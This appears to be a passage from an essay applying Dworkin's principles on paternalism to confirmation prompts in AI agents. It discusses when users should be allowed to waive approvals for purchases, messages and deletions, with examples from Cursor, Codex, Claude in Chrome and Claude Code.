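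A user who can't switch off a confirmation can often move to a less careful agent that doesn't have one. In coding, examples include Cursor's "Run Everything" mode and the Codex flag that turns off both approvals and the sandbox. These options don't show that many users leave. Most of Yan's participants probably wouldn't, since they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Experienced users who run agents all day are more likely to leave.

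Suppose users lose an average of $10 a year to agent mistakes without confirmations and $5 with them, while those who leave for a tool with weaker safeguards lose $20. A fixed confirmation would reduce the average loss across all these users as long as fewer than a third left. These numbers are also made up, but they suggest that the confirmation could still reduce losses overall if a few users left. A company could keep most of those users by offering a laborious opt-out, and its other safeguards would still protect them.

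### Purchases, messages and deletions

Dworkin ends his essay with two principles for paternalistic laws. The authorities have to show how serious and how likely the harm is, and if they can achieve the same end without restricting liberty, they must do that, even at great expense. These principles are a reasonable standard for an AI company that says it is protecting people from themselves, even though it isn't a government and its users can leave.

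**Purchases.** A company should let the user waive confirmations for goods she can return, because it is her money and a spending cap is less restrictive. A general waiver shouldn't cover things she can't return, but she should still be able to approve a particular concert ticket in advance if she names the event and the maximum price and knows she won't get a refund. A confirmation she can't switch off isn't paternalistic for purchases that earn the agent's provider a commission, because it protects her from the provider, not from herself.

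The company can refuse to let users waive confirmations for messages without being paternalistic, as long as the rule covers only the riskier messages identified earlier and not routine ones to regular contacts. "Skip all approvals" in Claude in Chrome gets this backwards, since the agent may not make even a small purchase that the user approves but has no listed requirement to stop before it sends an email.

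Users should not be able to switch off the confirmation for deletions in shared folders, which a program can often recognise. For the user's own files, a backup would restrict her less than a mandatory confirmation. If the company keeps backups for, say, 30 days, it has no good reason to refuse her waiver. As long as agents still delete the wrong things, a company that can't keep backups may reasonably make the confirmation hard to switch off, but not impossible. Claude Code's launch variable is closer to the right answer than Cowork's prompt.
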